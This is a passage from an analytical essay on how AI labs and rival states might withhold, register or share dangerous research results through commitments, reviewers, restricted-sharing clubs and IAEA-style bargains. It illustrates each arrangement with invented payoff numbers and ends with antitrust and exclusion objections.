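The lab could hash the parts of its document separately and reveal only the part that describes test results. Rivals would then learn what the method can do, but not how it works. They would still have to take the results on trust, and they might start trying to work out the method themselves, as other teams did after AlphaFold 2 and o1.

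Even unopened strings can leak information. If a lab that normally publishes one a year suddenly publishes ten, its rivals may conclude that it has made a breakthrough. The lab can avoid this by publishing one string every month, whether or not it has anything to withhold.

A confidential register can give a lab some recognition earlier. Each lab would describe the results it was withholding to a trusted body, which could publish the number of entries each year without revealing what they were or who made them. The body could also check whether two labs had found the same method, but it would need readable descriptions rather than cryptographic hashes, because changing one word in a document produces a completely different hash.

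Telling two labs that they have the same method would help them decide whether they need a pact. It would also reveal that they are close competitors, which is the most dangerous thing for them to learn in a decisive race. The body could tell them that a pact would be worthwhile without naming the method, but a lab with only one recent discovery could probably guess it.

The register would also be an attractive target for spies. If ten labs each entered 20 results, one successful break-in could expose 200. Entries that describe what a method does without explaining how it works would reduce the damage but make duplicates harder to identify. Nobody could tell from the register alone whether a lab had left something out.

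Outside reviewers could look for omissions by reading a lab's internal papers, interviewing its researchers, and examining records of what it has shared with partners. They could then confirm publicly that the lab had withheld dangerous results for good reason, without describing the results. Unlike a string of characters, their confirmation would help others distinguish caution from commercial secrecy or a lack of discoveries.

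Reviewers would also make private breaches riskier. In the repeated game, if they have a probability p of catching a private breach in each round, restraint holds when

δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2p)

If p is 10 per cent, the required weight is 0.83. If reviewers raise p to 50 per cent, the required weight falls to 0.5. Reviewers would therefore be most useful for an agreement that forbids private transfers, and would add less to one that forbids only publication, since other labs can see a breach for themselves.

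But reviewers need to see more than anyone else outside the lab, and they could leak a method or later work for a competitor. The lab could show them the papers on its own premises, forbid them to take copies, and make them wait before joining a rival. Labs might also try to control what reviewers publish, as Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly did with outside evaluators, but a reviewer who needs the lab's permission to report a breach would give the lab's rivals little reassurance.

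American labs could probably agree on a register or a team of reviewers, especially with their government's support. American and Chinese labs would find this much harder, because each would suspect the other's government of using the arrangement to spy. They could start with dated strings, which require neither side to let outsiders in. A lab could then prove later that it had kept a method unpublished, but the other side would still have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to find out whether the lab had secretly given the method to its country's military.

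## Restricted sharing among allies and bargains with rivals

Labs that simply agree not to publish get only their rivals' silence in return. In a restricted-sharing club, members also get each other's research, which they withhold from everyone else.

Suppose a lab gains 1 a year from each other member's results and 3 a year from publishing its own. In a club of n members the lab gains n − 1, so it breaks even with four members and does better than publishing only with five or more. This makes a club hard to start. A lab that expects only one or two others to join would rather publish, so the founders have to join at the same time.

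The club is still worse for its members than a field in which everyone publishes. If five labs all published, each would gain 4 from the others' results and 3 from publishing its own, for a total of 7, compared with 4 in the club. Labs therefore need some other reason to form a club, such as a shared fear of misuse. Once the club exists, access to the other members' research helps keep them in it.

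### How large a club should be

In 1965 the economist James Buchanan published a theory of clubs, such as swimming clubs, in which each new member shares the costs but adds to the crowding. The club is the right size when these two effects balance. In a research club, each new member adds to the risk of leaks instead. If each member independently has a 5 per cent chance a year of leaking what it knows, the chance that at least one of ten members leaks in a given year is about 40 per cent.

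| Members | Value of the others' results | Chance of a leak within a year | Expected value of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 19% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 23% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 40% | 5.4 |
| 20 | 19 | 64% | 6.8 |
| 30 | 29 | 79% | 6.2 |

The last column assumes that a year's results are worth nothing to members if they leak. Under that assumption, a lab needs four other members, rather than three, before joining beats publishing. Membership is most valuable in a club of about 20, but a club that size will probably leak within the year. Its members may accept that risk because most of the harm from a leaked attack method falls on other people, so if they choose the club's size themselves, they will tend to admit too many labs.

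The club can reduce this danger if each member keeps its dangerous methods secret from the others. Members could still share useful, harmless research and expel anyone who publishes a dangerous method. A method known only to the lab that found it has a 5 per cent chance of leaking each year, even in a club of ten.

The effect of admitting a new member also depends on what it already knows. A lab that has found the method independently could publish it at any time, so admitting that lab removes a likely publisher without spreading the method. Sharing the method with a lab that lacks it only adds another possible leak.

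### Why members stay or leave

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving it and no outsider gains by joining. In 1994 he found that such a treaty could keep many members only if cooperation gained them little, largely because a country that leaves still enjoys the cleaner air that the others produce.

A research club has an advantage here, since a lab that leaves loses access to the others' results. It does still benefit from whatever attacks the club's silence prevents, and it keeps everything it has already read. In the club of five, a member could read the others' research for a year and then publish its own, which would bring it 4 + 3 = 7. After its expulsion it would get 3 a year by publishing alone, instead of 4. Staying is at least as good if the weight δ that it gives to next year's payoff satisfies

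δ ≥ 3/(n − 1)

In a club of five, a lab has to value a payoff next year at 75 per cent or more of the same payoff now for staying to be worthwhile. In a club of ten, 33 per cent is enough. Members of larger clubs therefore have less reason to leave, but leaks are more likely, at least when the club circulates its secrets among members.

A club is harder to make work when its members are unequal. If the others' results are worth only 0.5 each to a leading lab, that lab needs six partners to make up for not publishing, and sharing its own results helps those partners catch up. The club could let the leader share less or later, but then the other labs gain less from joining.

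Members also have to agree on what to withhold. Gan finds that a common rule reduces risk much more than one lab's restraint. That result is about the pace of research, but a common rule would also ease the weakest-link problem in publication.

### What existing arrangements share

Existing arrangements share much less than a full research club would:

| Arrangement | What participants share | With whom | Does it cover research results? |
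|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities | Member companies | Partly, through safety findings and evidence of capabilities |
| Exchange on distillation | Information about attempts to copy models | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI | No |
| Project Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber | Access to models with strong cyber skills | Selected defenders | No, although users learn what the models can do |
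| Network of government AI institutes | Testing methods and results | Participating governments | Research on testing, not developers' training methods |

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all six had signed a voluntary agreement to share information (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The agreement covers ways around a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

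The companies have used it to exchange improved safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum also plans to produce materials too sensitive to publish, and to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership.

A member that discovered the method for finding software flaws could warn the others that models were about to become much better at hacking, without explaining the method. The Forum's public descriptions mention no duty to withhold a paper. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that outsiders cannot tell how the companies would enforce their agreement, if at all, because its full text is not public. The comment suggests that the Forum could give labs a private channel for safety research,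 since managers might let competitors see work they would not publish.

City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, citing Bloomberg, says Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also used the Forum to exchange information on distillation. This protects their revenue and can also help prevent misuse. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told a House subcommittee that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that criminals can use the copy freely if the copy's developer releases it.

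These exchanges show that fierce competitors can share sensitive information, but they are weak evidence that the same companies would join a club that required them to give something up. No company would have gained credit by publishing a list of suspicious customers, so a company that shared its list privately gave up nothing comparable to the 3 in the example.

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave partners early access to Mythos. OpenAI began a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Both give security specialists a capability they use to find and repair flaws, without requiring them to share research in return. Selective access can give defenders a head start, but it does not change a rival's reasons for publishing, because a competing lab gains nothing from either programme by withholding its own research.

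Nine countries and the European Union launched the network of government institutes in November 2024, and its members have since tested models together. China was not a founding member. Joint testing could help allies decide which results are dangerous enough to withhold, but an institute cannot share a training method that the developer has never shown it.

### A bargain with a rival

All these arrangements are among companies or governments that already trust each other to some extent. The simplest way to share with a rival state is to give it something that also protects the giver. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that states might similarly share techniques for keeping AI under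 control, if doing so would reduce risk worldwide without revealing commercial or military secrets.

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* analyses a harder case, in which the laggard gives up work on one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. No court enforces the agreement, but each side keeps it because breaking it would restart the race.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a bargain can work. The winner of the race gets a prize worth 100. If the laggard races, it spends 10 on research and makes discoveries worth 18 to it along the way. Accidents from its research do 5 in damage to each side. Under the bargain, the leader is sure to win and shares discoveries worth 20 to the laggard. The leader loses 12 in advantage by sharing them.

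| Laggard's distance behind | Its chance of winning | Laggard's gain: race or bargain | Leader's loss: race or bargain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 28 or 20 | 30 or 12 | The laggard refuses |
| 9 months | 12% | 15 or 20 | 17 or 12 | Both accept |
| 18 months | 4% | 7 or 20 | 9 or 12 | The leader refuses |

When the laggard is three months behind, its chance of winning is too good to give up. At 18 months behind, it would gladly take the bargain, but it no longer threatens the leader enough for the leader to make the concessions the bargain requires. This is why Stafford and Trager find that, when the rewards of being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

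The upper limit depends on how much the leader fears accidents. If accidents reduced each side's payoff by 10 instead of 5, the leader would lose 14 by racing at 18 months, so it would share. A laggard with no chance of winning would then lose 2 by racing, so it would drop out without being offered anything. The value of the prize matters too. If it were only 20, the leader would lose at most 10 by racing at any of these distances, so it would never share.

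Money often can't prevent a race in the same way. When the leader is nine months ahead, both sides would prefer a payment of 16 to a race, since the laggard would gain 15 by racing and the leader would lose 17. If the leader pays immediately, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader promises to pay nine months later, the laggard stands still while the leader advances, and the gap grows to 18 months. The leader would then lose only 9 in a race, so it would rather break its promise than pay 16. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Paying in instalments has the same problem once the gap has grown.

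If the leader shares discoveries instead of promising money, it can keep the gap at nine months. The laggard could still return to the race with a 12 per cent chance of winning, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. If the laggard were waiting for money, that threat would weaken over time.

*The IAEA Solution* also finds that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. Suppose the laggard in the example could race in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries, but had to keep its programme so small to stay hidden that its chance of winning was only 8 per cent. It would gain 8 on average and spend 10, so it would lose by racing even before counting the risk of getting caught. A rival that could hide a large programme would still be a problem.

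The bargain differs from the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe. In their pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader pauses once it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. Neither firm shares anything, whereas in Stafford and Trager's bargain the laggard stops and needs compensation for doing so.

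### Applying the bargain to AI research

Nobody knows which real gaps between the United States and China would suit a bargain, partly because there is more than one way to measure a gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from catch-up time, how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. If the leader stopped, a follower six months behind that advances twice as fast as the leader did would catch up in three months. Catch-up time probably matters more in a bargain because it affects how serious the follower's threat is.

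Distillation and other ways of copying can also give the laggard a reason to refuse the bargain. If it could get half of the shared discoveries by copying the leader's models, racing at nine months would be worth 15 + 10 = 25 to it, more than the 20 it gets from the bargain. The leader therefore has to limit copying before it can trade its research.

The rival might also use the help to build up arms. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) model transfers of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, between a leader and a laggard that may each build up arms. In the example here, the danger of a buildup would raise the leader's loss from sharing above 12. At nine months, the bargain would fail if that loss rose above 17.

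The model concerns promises not to develop a technology, which differ a little from promises not to publish. Suppose a Chinese lab has found the method for spotting software flaws. It can still publish the method next year however far behind it falls, so its threat to publish does not weaken as the gap grows. An American lab that fears misuse would therefore have a reason to keep paying, possibly in cash, until software companies had repaired their programs. But paying for silence would also encourage other labs to look for dangerous methods so that they could sell their silence too.

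If the American lab mainly wants to keep the Chinese one behind, almost any sharing defeats the purpose. Such a bargain suits a government that is more worried about what its rival might build or publish than about having a smaller lead.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Stafford and Trager named their solution after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and their bargain resembles the one in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and can get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The technology that the laggard gives up corresponds to weapons, and the discoveries that the leader shares correspond to nuclear power.

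A state that accepts this help trains engineers and builds reactors that would help it resume a weapons program if it left the treaty. In the model, the leader keeps its side of the bargain because the other state has this ability, but critics of the treaty see it as the main danger. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, notes their argument that sharing peaceful technology has led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. India, which never joined the treaty, carried out its 1974 nuclear test with plutonium from a reactor supplied by Canada.

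Trager still regards non-proliferation as a promising template for some new weapons technologies. A few powerful states would keep the technology and have an incentive to stop others from getting it, while the other states would receive security guarantees. He doubts that powerful states would accept much more than this, writing that arms control "does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful".

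AI research would be harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts, because a better training method may help a model both to design medicines and to break into computers. It would also be harder to inspect, since a state could hide a method on a single disk, whereas nuclear inspectors can look for buildings and measure uranium. The nuclear powers already had their weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, but countries competing over AI don't know how valuable the technology they are giving up will be.

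*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that even the IAEA, which can inspect sites and report a suspected breach to the UN Security Council, must leave it to the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force. An AI agency with the same powers could not punish the United States or China, because either could veto a resolution against itself. As in the model, the bargain would have to depend on each side wanting to avoid a renewed race.

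### Objections to clubs

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading labs agreed to share their best methods and keep them from everyone else, a start-up could reasonably complain that they had formed a cartel. The Frontier Model Forum says its procedures ensure compliance, but jointly withholding research is harder to defend than warning a competitor about an attack.

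Meserole told the subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what they may share under antitrust and export control law, and on whether information they give to the government might become public. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also calls for clearer protections in a May issue brief. The Forum represents the companies that would benefit, but the uncertainty is real.

A club of labs could reduce its legal risk by covering only dangerous results and letting an outside body decide which results those are. But members would gain less from such a club, because the incentive to join comes from pooling commercially valuable research, which is also the activity that most resembles a cartel. Labs that want to pool this research and still limit their legal risk would probably need the government's express permission.

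Restricted sharing could entrench the leading companies. If ten labs share their results only with each other, each member reads the work of nine other labs while an outsider reads none of it and may never catch up. Leaders can also secure a privileged place in an institution, as they have at the IAEA, where 13 of the 35 seats on the governing board go to states with advanced nuclear technology and the member states elect the other 22.

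Members of a research-sharing club are more likely to keep its rules if they have privileges to lose. The club could still limit those privileges by admitting any lab that meets a published security standard and by releasing harmless results after a fixed period. Releasing results would help universities and start-ups most, since they may be unable to afford the security that membership requires.

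Excluded labs can form a club of their own. With the payoffs used earlier, five such labs would each gain 4 by pooling their results, compared with 3 by publishing alone. A club organised by China could help its labs catch up with American ones, and each side might race harder because it could no longer see the other's work.

A second club is less of a problem for preventing misuse, and it may even help, because five outsiders without a club might publish a method that two closed clubs would keep from criminals. The greater danger is that excluded labs respond by publishing everything to win users and weaken the club's advantage. Members could discourage this by sharing safety research and urgent warnings with outsiders, including Chinese labs, even if they share nothing else.

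Sharing research only among leading labs and large software companies leaves out many organisations that need protection. Meserole points to small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which often have weak defences and outdated procedures. Skilled attackers used to consider some of them not worth the effort, but automation makes attacking them easier.

The club can protect these operators without giving them the method. If members repair a widely used program, a small hospital benefits when it installs the update. This does little for a water company whose equipment no longer receives updates, or for a town that runs software written only for it. Members could scan such systems for their owners without revealing the method, and help replace the ones they cannot repair. That work costs money, and members who each pay only for their own security have little reason to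 do it unless a government contributes.
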